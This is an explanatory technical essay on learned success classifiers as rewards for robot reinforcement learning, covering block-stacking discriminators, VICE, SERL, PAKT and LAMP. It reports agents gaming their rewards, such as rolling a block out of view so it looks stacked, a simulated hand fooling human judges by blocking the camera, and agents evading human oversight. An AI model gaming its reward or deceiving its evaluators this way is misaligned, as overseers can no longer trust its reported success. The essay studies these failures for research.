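Choosing the frames still required some knowledge of the task. Using the last third works because a stack stays in place once it is built and because operators kept recording long enough. If an operator took 27 seconds to place the block and stopped recording at 30, only 3 of the last 10 seconds would show a stack. The rule would not work for a task whose end looks like its beginning, such as opening and then closing a drawer.

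### What the five runs achieved

Two of five training runs learned to stack, and the better one reached a success rate of 55%. Behavioural cloning reached only 15% to 29%, even though it had the operators' actions as well as the video. But the 55% comes from the best of five runs, and identifying that run requires success labels. With so few runs, the true chance that a run learns to stack could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

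The runs that failed may have failed for different reasons. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a video-language model, distinguishes two kinds of failure by comparing the reward model's success scores with true success. When the scores are high but true success is low, the agent is exploiting the reward. When both are low, the reward is too flat or noisy to learn from. A designer can't decide what to change from the success rate alone, because exploitation calls for a recognizer that is harder to fool, while a flat reward calls for better guidance early in training.

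One of Reed and colleagues' agents exploited the reward by rolling the top block into the background, where it looked stacked from the camera's position.

### Why one camera cannot rule out a false stack

A camera pixel records the direction light came from but not how far it travelled. When a camera is angled down at a table, objects appear higher in the image if they are farther away or higher up, so a block behind another can appear to sit on top of it.

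Suppose the camera is 50 cm above the table and 60 cm in front of the lower block, and both blocks are 4 cm wide. The centre of a stacked block is 6 cm above the table. A block lying on the table has its centre at 2 cm, and if it is about 5.5 cm further back, its centre is on the same line of sight and appears at the same point in the image. The two images still differ slightly, because the lower block partly hides the one behind it and the extra distance makes that block look about 8% smaller. Differences of that size can easily disappear when a network reduces a small image to 128 features.

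Once real and false stacks have the same features, more training cannot help, because D_goal is a function of the features and must give both the same score. The agent's false stacks enter training as negative examples and push that score down, while the demonstrators' real stacks push it up. Suppose 90% of the goal frames and 50% of the agent's frames look like a stack. The ideal score for those frames is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, whether the agent's stacks are all real or all false. The folded arm from the earlier example therefore loses its reward because nothing in the demonstrations resembles it, but the rolled block keeps its reward because it resembles what the operators built.

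People make the same mistake when they have the same view. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes work with DeepMind in which a simulated robot was trained from human judgments to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, and the people judging the video thought it had succeeded. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that the judges could estimate depth. The judges had far more visual knowledge than a one-layer discriminator, so their error suggests that the problem is missing information in the image rather than the discriminator's small size.

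*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had described the general problem as "partially observed goals". Its example is a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how much mess it sees, so it can do well by closing its eyes. The paper notes that a reward based only on observations and actions can in principle always do as well as the true one, but it may have to depend on a long history. In the stacking case, a recognizer given the whole episode could have detected the block rolling backwards, but D_goal scores one moment at a time, when the evidence may already be out of sight.

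A second camera would be a more direct fix. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, such as by averaging them or taking the lowest. If the false stack scores 0.95 from the front and 0.05 from the side, the average is 0.50 and the minimum is 0.05, so the minimum gives much better protection. They also warn that one bad behaviour can score well on all the rewards at once. That risk applies to the formula above because it averages two discriminators that both depend on the same camera.

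The exact block positions in the simulator exposed the trick. A team without them could easily overlook it, as *CriticHack* (2026) found with recent reward models that score a robot from camera images and a written instruction. A robot told to open the middle drawer could open the upper one and score just as high. Such wrong-object failures increased during training, but neither of the usual checks revealed them, because the success rate also rose and the reward model could still separate successes from failures overall. The researchers found the problem by reading object positions from the simulator, then also observed it on a physical robot.

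*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of learning systems behaving in ways their developers had not expected, including manipulation agents that got past human oversight. These cases make the rolled block seem less likely to be a peculiarity of one small discriminator, though a collection of anecdotes cannot show how often such behavior happens.

### Why the score for a stack falls as the agent improves

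Even with a perfect view of the blocks, D_goal would differ from a stack check, because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose 90% of the goal frames show a stack and the other 10% show the arm still lowering the block. Let q be the share of the agent's frames that show a stack. The formula for the ideal discriminator gives

D_goal(stack) = 0.9 / (0.9 + q)

D_goal(other) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 1 − q).

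| Agent frames that show a stack | Score for a stack frame | Score for any other frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.67 |

For a beginner, the recognizer works almost like the hand-written reward. When half the agent's frames show a stack, the gap between the scores for frames with and without one falls from 0.90 to 0.48. The gap reaches zero at 90%, and beyond that the agent earns more per frame without a stack. More generally, if a share p of goal frames and a share q of the agent's frames show a stack, cross-multiplying the two fractions and cancelling terms shows that stack frames score higher exactly when q is less than p.

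A hand-written reward increases with the number of frames that contain a stack, whereas D_goal rewards the agent for matching the proportion of such frames in the goal frames. Both encourage more stacking while the agent is bad at the task, but they conflict once it exceeds that proportion. This follows from the guarantee Ho and Ermon proved, because an agent can depart from the demonstrator's behaviour by stacking too often as well as too rarely.

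The share of frames with a stack differs from the success rate. If an agent always stacks the blocks 15 seconds into a 30-second episode and then keeps still, it has a stack in 50% of its frames. If it always stacks them after 2 seconds, it has one in 93%. Both agents succeed every time, but the faster one is past the 90% point. It could return to that point by working more slowly, taking its tower apart, or failing in about 4% of episodes. The designer cannot use D_goal to rule out the last of these.

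The other half of the reward lowers the turning point. If the first two thirds of each demonstration contain no stacks, only 30% of all demonstration frames show one, and D scores stack frames below the rest once they exceed 30% of the agent's data. With α = 0.5, the combined reward favours stack frames only until they make up about 65% of that data. An agent that stacks after 2 seconds reaches that share at a success rate of about 70%. It is unclear whether this effect helped hold the best run at 55%, since camera tricks and ordinary failures to learn would also lower the figure.

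Some of the example's assumptions make the problem look worse than it would be in practice. It assumes that the recognizer is ideal and has fully caught up with the agent, but a recognizer trained from a replay buffer lags behind. If half the buffer dates from when the agent showed stacks in 1% of frames and half from when it showed them in 95%, the average is 48%, and stack frames still score 0.65 against 0.16 for the rest. Old failures in the buffer therefore help keep the reward for stacking high, at least until newer data replace them.

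Keeping unfinished stacks out of the positive examples matters even more. If every positive example showed a finished stack, the score for other frames would always be 0 and the score for stack frames would fall only from 0.99 to 0.50, so stack frames would always score higher. A designer can get closer to this by using the last tenth of each demonstration instead of the last third, but the positive examples would then be fewer and less varied. Even with pure examples, the reward for a stack would halve as the agent improved, because training labels the agent's own successes as failures. Later methods correct for this mislabelling.

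The example also treats all stack frames as alike, but a discriminator that uses spurious features may score a real stack near zero long before the agent reaches 90%. Finally, the example counts every frame equally, whereas Chirra and colleagues define the theory's frequencies with a weight of γᵗ on the frame at step t, so early frames count for more.

### Updating the recognizer instead of freezing it

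Two years before the block-stacking experiment, Amodei and colleagues proposed "adversarial reward functions" as one defence against agents exploiting errors in their reward functions. They observed that the agent searches for these errors, while the reward function usually stays fixed. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that explores to find situations that the learning system treats as highly rewarding but a person would label as bad. They compared this to generative adversarial networks and added that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the agent it checks.

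D_goal implements only part of this proposal. It changes in response to the agent but does not explore, so it learns about a loophole only after the agent has started to use it. It may have as few as 128 weights, so it is hard to call it more powerful than the agent. Most importantly, no person labels anything. In the original proposal, a person could view the rolled block from any position and would label it a failure and a real stack a success, whereas D_goal's training procedure labels both as failures.

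In the same paper, Amodei and colleagues also give a reason for freezing the reward function. The agent cannot influence a reward function trained in advance, though such a function can no longer learn, which may open other weaknesses. The table above shows a mild form of the agent's influence. By stacking often, the agent changes the data D_goal learns from and reduces its own reward for stacking.

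The best evidence on freezing comes from rewards learned from human preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model r̂ so that the probability of preferring clip 1 is

exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)),

where Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The agent trains on r̂, its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the new comparisons update r̂.

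Christiano and colleagues tested whether the updates mattered by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips came from an unskilled agent, so the reward model learned only about the part of the game that such an agent encounters.

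A frozen model might do better if it had first seen skilled play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this on nine games. They froze the reward model from each game's most successful run, after it had trained alongside an agent for 50 million steps, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the actual score collapsed.

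The frozen models had withstood one agent's attempts to exploit them, but a second agent still found ways to do so. A team therefore cannot train the goal recognizer D_goal against one agent, save it, and expect it to work as a fixed reward for the next. The team has to keep updating it for as long as an agent is learning from its score.

Even with updating, Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily in some runs while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. But exploitation persisted only when they stopped the feedback.

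In the preference experiments, the updates to the reward model contained correct information about the task. When the agent exploited the reward model, the next comparisons ranked that behaviour below real progress, and when the agent improved, they ranked the improvement higher. D_goal gets only the agent's images, all with the same label. The preference experiments are therefore strong evidence that a frozen reward is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that updating without preference labels is enough.

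Labeling also takes time. The full schedule in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours at the rate they assume. In most of their runs, a program made the comparisons from the game's own score, so a hand-written reward still determined what counted as better, even though the agents never received the score as a reward. Human labels also caused errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human labeler penalized dying, which the game does not, and the agent became passive.

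Christiano and colleagues also removed a less obvious source of task information by letting episodes continue when a simulated robot fell over, instead of ending them. Reed and colleagues end episodes early, but they avoid the problem because the ending depends on D rather than on a hand-written test for failure.

### Surpassing the demonstrator

Some of the agents trained without a task reward stacked the blocks in less than 2 seconds, while the human operators took up to 30. This seems to contradict the theory, because a perfect imitator would be as slow as its demonstrator. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) lists it as a weakness of Ho and Ermon's method that the learned policy will not be optimal if the demonstrations are not. Ibarz and colleagues likewise write that imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance.

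The agent's strong incentive to hurry comes from the discount factor, γ, which a person chose and which makes later rewards count for less. D_goal's positive examples show what the end of the task looks like but not how long it took. Suppose the agent takes ten actions per second, γ is 0.99, and stack frames score 0.99 on D_goal while others score 0.09. With α = 0.5, having a stack adds 0.45 to the reward at each step. Over a very long episode, a stack finished after 2 seconds adds about 37 to the return, and one finished after 30 seconds adds about 2.

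Both discriminators partly counteract this incentive. D rewards resemblance to the whole recording, including the slow approach, and D_goal stops giving stacks higher scores once they are too common. The speed probably developed while the recognizer still scored stacks far above everything else.

The comparison of times also overstates the agent's advantage. Thirty seconds was the upper end of the operators' range, and they were steering a robot arm through a computer interface, which is much slower than stacking blocks by hand. The agent didn't have to use that interface. Its best run was faster than the operators but still failed in 45% of attempts.

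Agents that learn from preferences can surpass a demonstrator in a broader sense, because the labels can rank behaviour that no demonstration contains. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Ibarz and colleagues report that their agent beat its human demonstrator, an expert player, in two games. It averaged 19 points in Pong, where the expert averaged −8, and 1,200 in the racing game Enduro, where the expert averaged 641.

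One variant of their method is similar to D_goal in that it automatically labelled clips from the demonstrations as better than clips from the agent's early behaviour. This helped in the three games where exploration is hardest, but it hurt in Breakout because the expert had never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it.

For block stacking, the equivalent would be a tower straighter or more stable than any the operators built. It would appear in the agent's data but not in the demonstrations, so an ideal D_goal would score it 0. A less exact recognizer might score it as highly as an ordinary stack, but nothing in its training would lead it to score the tower higher. Żołna, Reed and colleagues later solved harder manipulation tasks from pixels without any task reward, again by imitating human operators.

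## Teaching real robots from pictures of the finished task

Reed and colleagues took their examples of success from the ends of demonstrations, so people had to perform the task 500 times before training could start. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that needs only pictures of the finished task, not demonstrations. A person can put a mug on a coaster and photograph it without knowing how a robot arm should push the mug there.

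The team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested VICE only in simulation. Later groups at Berkeley and Stanford applied it to physical robots and had to reduce how much the robots practiced.

### Success as an event with a probability

VICE treats success as an event that may or may not happen at each step. The reward at step t is log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability that the event happens at that step, given what the robot observes and does. This reward is never positive because a probability is at most 1. Fu and colleagues note that a designer can write any bounded reward this way by first subtracting a constant to make its highest value 0.

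The logarithm helps an agent that is still far from success. Suppose a classifier gives one image a probability of 0.0001 and a better image 0.001. The probabilities differ by only 0.0009, but their logarithms are −9.2 and −6.9, so the reward for the better image is 2.3 higher.

The designer also has to decide when the event should happen. Fu and colleagues call this choice a query and describe three options:

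- ALL asks for the event at every step. The probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up to a return of log p₁ + log p₂ + …
- ANY asks for the event at least once, which gives a return of log [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) …].
- AT asks for the event at one chosen step, such as the last, and counts only the reward for that step.

Two attempts of three steps each show how ALL and ANY differ. In the cautious attempt, the probability of success is 0.5 at every step. In the bold one, it is 0.01, 0.01 and then 0.95. ALL scores an attempt by the log probability that every step succeeds, so the cautious attempt gets −2.1 and the bold one gets −9.3. This suits balancing, where the robot has to succeed at every step. ANY uses the log probability that at least one step succeeds, so the bold attempt scores higher, with −0.05 against −0.13. This suits tasks such as putting a book on a shelf.

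Fu and colleagues compared ALL and ANY on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target, using hand-written success probabilities. The block's average distance from the target was almost the same, at 0.59 for ALL and 0.61 for ANY, but its minimum distance was smaller with ANY, at 0.25 compared with 0.36 for ALL. They report a similar pattern for a running figure, but one of those results can't be right as printed, because the minimum distance for ALL is larger than the average.

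### Training the classifier against the policy

When nobody can write the probabilities by hand, VICE learns them through the adversarial loop. The success examples are the positives, and the states the current policy visits, paired with the actions it takes there, are the negatives. VICE then uses the learned probability to compute the policy's reward under the chosen query.

The second block-stacking discriminator learned in nearly the same way, but VICE gives its discriminator a particular form, which it takes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

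D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here p is the learned event probability and π(a|s) is how likely the current policy is to choose action a in state s. The training procedure can look up π exactly, so it only has to learn p. As the policy changes, π accounts for part of the change, and p can keep describing success even after D has fallen to 1/2.

The correction is incomplete, because π says how often the agent chooses an action once it is in a state but not how often it gets there. Setting this D equal to the ideal discriminator from the first section and solving for p gives

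p(s, a) = p_goal(s, a) / p_agent(s),

where p_goal describes the success examples. If the agent starts reaching the finished state ten times as often, the learned probability for that state falls to a tenth and its log-reward drops by 2.3. VICE therefore shares the weakness of the block-stacking recognizer, whose score for a stack fell as the agent improved. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their negative examples are biased because the method ignores changes in which states the policy visits.

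### How a learned reward beat the true one

Fu and colleagues tested the loop on three simulated tasks. A point had to find its way through a small maze seen from above, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away, and an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The maze and the pushing task used camera images. They compared VICE with two other rewards:

- An offline classifier, which they trained to separate the success examples from the states that a random policy visits, and then froze.
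- The true sparse signal, which pays 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Query | Offline classifier | VICE | True sparse signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
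| Pusher | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The offline classifier failed on the two harder tasks, just as the frozen classifier failed in block stacking. Under the ANY query, the ant finished farther from its goal than it had started.

VICE also beat the true signal on those tasks. The true signal is never wrong, but an agent that never pushes the cylinder into the goal region earns 0 on every attempt and has nothing to learn from. VICE's reward is less accurate but varies everywhere. An image of the cylinder halfway to the target partly resembles the success examples and is rare early in training, so it scores higher than an image of the starting position. Once the agent often gets halfway, those images become common among the negative examples and their score falls, so the agent earns more by pushing the cylinder further.

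Fu and colleagues call this a shaping effect, after the practice of adding credit for partial progress to a reward. On the pushing task, VICE performed about as well as a dense reward they wrote using the exact positions of the arm, cylinder and target. In the maze, the true signal did best, presumably because an agent can find the exit by chance and then benefits from an exact reward. On the pushing task, the methods differ by much more than the spread between runs. The ant results are less certain, because the agents trained on the true signal varied widely.

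The VICE agents were trained without a task reward, and the final distances were used only for evaluation. But VICE needed 500 examples for the ant, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for the pusher, each with an action as well as a state. Somebody who arranged and photographed a real scene every ten seconds would need about 28 hours to collect 10,000 images. VICE also discarded old experience after each update and needed millions of steps. A million steps would take a week or more on the physical arm that the Berkeley group used next.

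### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

Singh, Yang and Levine, who had all worked on VICE, adapted it with two colleagues for a seven-jointed Sawyer arm in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. They trained the policy and the classifier from a replay buffer, so each step of practice could be used in many updates. They also paired each success example with an action that the current policy would choose, so the examples could be ordinary photographs with no recorded actions.

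To make do with only 80 photographs per task, the system also used a person's feedback during training. At fixed intervals, it showed the person the image from the robot's experience with the highest success score since the last query, and the person answered yes or no to whether the task was done.

Asking about the highest-scoring cases differs from the usual advice, which is to ask about the cases where the classifier is least certain. Singh and colleagues tried that and got poor results. A classifier used as a reward does not have to be accurate everywhere, but it must not give high scores to failures, because the policy will move towards whatever scores highest. Suppose a half-finished push scores 0.5 and a folded arm scores 0.99. Labelling the push would change little, but if nobody corrects the folded arm's score, the robot could spend the next hour practising folding its arm. Asking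 about high scores also avoids questions about obvious failures, which are common early on.

The answers had different effects in the two versions of the method. In RAQ, the version without adversarial training, the classifier learned only from labelled images, so a "no" corrected a false positive by adding a negative example. The combined version, VICE-RAQ, already treated everything in the replay buffer as a negative, so only a "yes" had an effect, by adding the image to the success examples.

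A "yes" helped correct a flaw in VICE, which labels the agent's successes as failures. The confirmed image stayed in the replay buffer as a negative, but it had much more weight as a positive. If training draws equally from 100 success images and 10,000 buffer images, each success image is drawn 100 times as often as each buffer image. The ideal score for an image that appears once in each set is then 100/101, or 0.99.

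A misleading camera angle can still cause errors when a person is asked. The person judged a picture, so a view that hid depth could mislead both the person and the classifier. Such views misled people who judged a simulated robot's grasps in OpenAI's experiment with DeepMind. Someone standing beside the robot might notice the error, but could be asked about a moment several minutes earlier.

### Smoothing the reward with mixup

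A neural network can switch from "failure" to "success" over a very small change in its input. Such a classifier works almost like a sparse reward, because nearly every unfinished state gets the same low score. Singh and colleagues softened it with mixup, a technique that trains a classifier on blends of two images and their labels:

new image = λ · image₁ + (1 − λ) · image₂

new label = λ · label₁ + (1 − λ) · label₂.

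If the first image shows a success, the second shows a failure, and λ is 0.3, the network receives a blend of 30% success and 70% failure and learns to output 0.3. Training draws a new λ between 0 and 1 for every pair, with all values equally likely in the setting Singh and colleagues tested. The classifier thus learns to change its output gradually between the two kinds of image, which gives the policy a smoother reward to optimize.

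The blended images look like double exposures, which a camera in the room would never record. Mixup therefore makes the score smoother without teaching the classifier which physical steps bring the task closer to completion. In simulation, it greatly improved performance on opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly lowered performance on pushing a mug.

### What the Sawyer arm learned

The physical robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Its policy received only camera images. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

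| Task | Practice | Questions | VICE with questions | Questions without VICE | VICE without questions | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Only the combination of questions and adversarial negatives worked on all three tasks. For draping, either questions alone or adversarial negatives alone (VICE) were enough. Questions alone got further than VICE alone with the mug, but not as far with the book.

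The table doesn't show how much each method's results vary between training runs. Singh and colleagues trained each method five times on each simulated task, and the results of both VICE alone and questions alone varied greatly between runs. A 0% or 60% in the table might therefore reflect an unlucky run. A method that succeeded in all ten trials could also have a true success rate of only about 70%.

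The draping task shows that a hand-written reward can be the worse option. Singh and colleagues wrote one that measured how far the gripper was from its final position, which they could compute without a camera. The robot moved the gripper straight there and failed to drape the cloth. A correct reward would have had to measure the cloth's shape.

The bookshelf had several empty slots, and the success photographs showed books in different slots. The robot usually chose the slot nearest to its starting position. A reward based on similarity to one goal picture would have trained the robot to put every book in the same slot. A classifier can accept several outcomes if the examples cover them.

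Human labels replaced reward code while the physical robot practised in these experiments. For each task, people supplied 80 labelled images beforehand and answered 25 to 75 questions during training, which takes about half an hour at 20 seconds per image and 5 seconds per answer. This is far less work than labelling tens of thousands of images, and it needs no programming. Singh and colleagues did use code to measure success during preparation, when they compared settings such as mixup on simulated tasks.

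### Keeping adversarial classifiers stable

When a physical robot practices a task, somebody also has to undo the task before the next attempt. In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained one policy to do the task and another to undo it, each with its own adversarial classifier. The first classifier used the last few frames of each demonstration as positive examples, much as Reed and colleagues had. The second used mainly the earlier frames, so it rewarded the robot for returning to situations from which the demonstrators had gone on to succeed.

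Telling demonstration frames from those of a policy early in training is much easier than learning the task, so a classifier can learn to separate them too soon and score every attempt near zero, as the deep pixel discriminator did in block stacking. To prevent this, Sharma and colleagues updated the classifier less often than the policy, randomly shifted and cropped its images, used mixup, and applied spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify differences in its input.

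After 10 to 30 hours of mostly unattended practice, the robot hung a cloth on a hook in 62% of trials, versus 26% for behavioural cloning. It covered a bowl with a cloth in 46% of trials versus 12%, and inserted a soft peg in 52% versus 4%. When a cube started in positions absent from the demonstrations, the robot grasped it in 82% of trials versus 8%.

Nobody labelled attempts during this practice, but the method used more than video. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task and 50 of undoing it, including the actions, and training penalized the policy for departing from those actions. In simulation, Sharma and colleagues found that this penalty and extra training on demonstration data mattered more with the learned reward than with the true one. They suggest that the policy needs more help from the demonstrations because the learned reward is noisier. They also tested several saved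 versions of each policy and reported the best, which they needed success labels to identify.

*REBOOT* (Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues, 2023) used VICE to teach a four-fingered robot hand to turn an object within its grip, a task that people find hard to demonstrate by remote control. For each target pose, a person placed the object in the hand and recorded about 400 success images. Demonstrations taught the robot only how to pick the object up again after a drop.

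Hu and colleagues call mixup and a gradient penalty essential for stability. Their penalty is

10 · (‖∇D‖ − 1)²,

where ‖∇D‖ measures how sharply the classifier's output changes with its input. The penalty is lowest when this slope equals 1, so it discourages both sudden jumps and flat stretches. They also switched off random parts of the network during training and used target labels slightly short of 0 and 1, which stops the classifier from becoming overconfident.

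The hand learned to turn a three-pronged object to within 5 degrees of its target in 80% of trials after about 6 hours. It reached 60% with a T-shaped pipe but only 30% with a toy football. The run with the three-pronged object reused experience of turning the same object to a different pose, while the other two reused experience with other objects. All three learned about twice as fast as runs from scratch. To reuse experience from other objects, Hu and colleagues had to return partly to frozen rewards. They kept the scores that each object's own classifier had given, because a classifier trained to recognize the pipe would score all the old images of the three-pronged object near zero.

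### The return of the fixed classifier

By 2024, adversarial training was one option among several. *SERL* offers hand-written rewards, a classifier trained on labelled successes and failures, and VICE, but none of its three main experiments used VICE. When the robot inserted a component into a circuit board, a program computed the reward from the gripper's position, assuming that the component did not slip. The other two tasks, routing a cable and moving an object between bins, used an ordinary classifier. After 20 demonstrations per task and less than an hour of training per policy, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

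In 2019, by contrast, the frozen classifier scored 0% on every Sawyer task. SERL also used a better learning algorithm, a better controller and an image network already trained to recognize general visual features, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of the reward. The later robots also started from demonstrations, which changes how much damage a false positive can do.

In an earlier example, 91% of a classifier's rewards were for failures, because the robot succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose demonstrations raise the success rate to 30% and the classifier still wrongly passes 1 in every 1,000 failures. In 1,000 attempts, the robot now earns an average of 300 rewards for successes and fewer than one for failures. The policy therefore learns almost entirely from correct rewards, even though the classifier is no more accurate.

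Demonstrations also reduce the need for the reward to guide exploration. VICE's graded score helped agents that had never seen the task performed. SERL draws half of every training batch from demonstrations, so the value network learns from successful behaviour starting with the first update, and a reward of 0 or 1 can be enough.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the robot practice and takes over when it goes wrong. These corrections are added to the training data. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), HIL-SERL's reward comes from a success classifier that is fitted and then given more examples to correct its errors, whereas VICE uses the states the policy visits as negative examples. *ReF-HIL* (2026) is a similar system that combines 20 initial demonstrations with human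 corrections.

### How PAKT's operators prepare the classifier

Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, describe a current version of the method in detail. They add a way for the operator to correct the robot by pushing it by hand, and their reward follows HIL-SERL's design. They train a separate classifier for each task, then freeze it. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.80 therefore gets the same reward as a score of 0.10, and raising a score from 0.90 to 0.99 doesn't increase the reward.

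The operator labels frames while steering the robot by holding down a button whenever the task is complete. Frames recorded with the button down become positive examples, and the rest become negatives. This produces about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task, roughly 30 to 40 times as many labelled images as in the Sawyer experiments. At ten frames per second, recording them would take only seven and a half minutes.

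The operator deliberately includes failures that look like successes, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted or touches the wrong slot. A nearly good enough policy often produces such failures, while a random policy rarely does. The offline classifier in the VICE experiments had only a random policy's states as negative examples, so it had little chance to learn to tell these failures from successes.

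These examples matter even more because the classifier checks every frame, and an attempt at PAKT's peg task can last 150 steps. If the classifier wrongly passed 1 frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, about 14% of full-length failures would contain at least one false reward. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to cluster in fewer attempts, but a classifier that checks every frame still needs a much lower error rate than one that checks each attempt once.

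The table compares HIL-SERL, HIL-SERL with PAKT's controller, and the full PAKT system. The intervention total is the area under the intervention-rate curve over training, so it reflects how much the operator had to steer.

| Task | HIL-SERL success | With PAKT's controller | PAKT success | HIL-SERL intervention total | PAKT intervention total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6,276 | 980 |
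| Memory module | 88% | 99% | 98% | 8,780 | 3,325 |
| Test fixture | 99% | 98% | 99% | 5,937 | 1,342 |
| Power connector | 85% | 98% | 99% | 9,286 | 1,327 |

The better controller raised success on the power connector from 85% to 98% without changing how the reward worked, so the fixed classifier was probably not what had limited HIL-SERL. Only the memory-module figures average several training runs, and one operator did all the steering.

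The operator's corrections also guard against exploitation of the classifier. If the robot folded its arm into a position that scored 0.9, the operator could take over and steer it back to the task. VICE makes a suspicious behaviour less rewarding by adding it to the negatives, while an operator can stop the robot from practising it. However, none of the PAKT experiments removed the corrections, so we don't know whether the classifier would have resisted exploitation without them. SERL's results suggest that such corrections are not always necessary.

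### When the same classifier trains and grades the robot

*LAMP* (2026) applies a similar reward to an arm with a multi-fingered hand. The operator marks successful states, the remaining states serve as negative examples, and the frozen classifier gives a reward of 1 when its score exceeds 0.90. Imitation alone, using 20 to 50 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 56.25% of trials on average, and reinforcement learning raised this to 98.75%, or 79 of 80 trials.

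The same experiments show how much a fixed classifier depends on sensible exploration. LAMP normally restricts the hand to movements like those in the demonstrations. When the policy controlled the hand's joints directly, with the same demonstrations and the same kind of reward, its success rate was 15% on one task and 0% on the other three. The robot almost never reached the successful outcomes that the classifier could recognize.

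The 98.75% success rate may be inflated, because the classifier that supplied the training reward also decided which evaluation trials counted as successes. If it accepted a badly placed bottle, the robot could learn to place bottles badly and the success rate would still rise. The imitation policy had never trained against the classifier, so any such exploitation would exaggerate the improvement from 56.25%. The researchers sorted the failed trials by cause, which suggests that people examined at least those recordings. A separate human judgment of all 80 trials would show whether the reported success rate is accurate.

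### Why narrow scenes help

PAKT's robot starts every attempt with the part already in its gripper. Its starting position varies by at most 2 centimetres in each horizontal direction, and its rotation by about 3 degrees. Both cameras sit on the robot's wrist, so they see the work area from nearly the same angle each time. Under these conditions, a few thousand labelled images can cover a large share of what the robot could see, and a frozen classifier needs that coverage to be safe from exploitation.

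A general-purpose reward model has to judge far more varied scenes. *Robometer* (2026) reports that one such model, RoboReward, often gave its highest score when a robot in a cluttered scene handled the wrong object. PAKT's operator can prevent a similar mistake by recording the memory module in the wrong slot and leaving the button up. That recording doesn't help with the power connector, which needs its own 4,500 labelled frames.

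## When an agent's successes are labelled as failures

PAKT's operator labels successes and failures by hand, so the classifier seldom trains on a mislabelled success. An adversarial recognizer has no hand labels, and its training procedure treats everything the agent does as a failure. That is nearly correct early in training but increasingly wrong as the agent improves. This mislabelling is why D_goal's score for a finished stack fell as the block-stacking agent got better.

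### Discarding the highest-scoring states

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction* (2018), where they taught an agent to follow instructions. Their method, AGILE, learns from instructions that are each paired with a goal state, a picture of the world after someone has carried the instruction out. The pictures don't show the steps that led to the goal state.

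The agent acts in GridLU, a simulated 5 × 5 grid that it sees as a small colour image. It can move, pick up blocks and drop them. A typical instruction is to put a red circle directly above a blue square. The main task has 990 such instructions, written in a formal language and built from five spatial relations.

The discriminator D(c, s) estimates the probability that state s is a goal state for instruction c. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step where D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The discriminator is trained with goal states and their instructions as positive examples, and the agent's own states and the instructions it was following as negative examples.

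Episodes last 30 steps. An agent that reaches its goal on step 8 and stays there spends 23 of them in a goal state, so about three quarters of its negatives are really successes. An ideal discriminator would then give a typical goal state a score of 1/(1 + 0.75), or 0.57, which still earns the reward. But if the agent prefers one goal state, and that state is twice as common among its successes as among the examples, the score falls to 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.40, and the agent gets no reward for a correct solution because it has used it too often.

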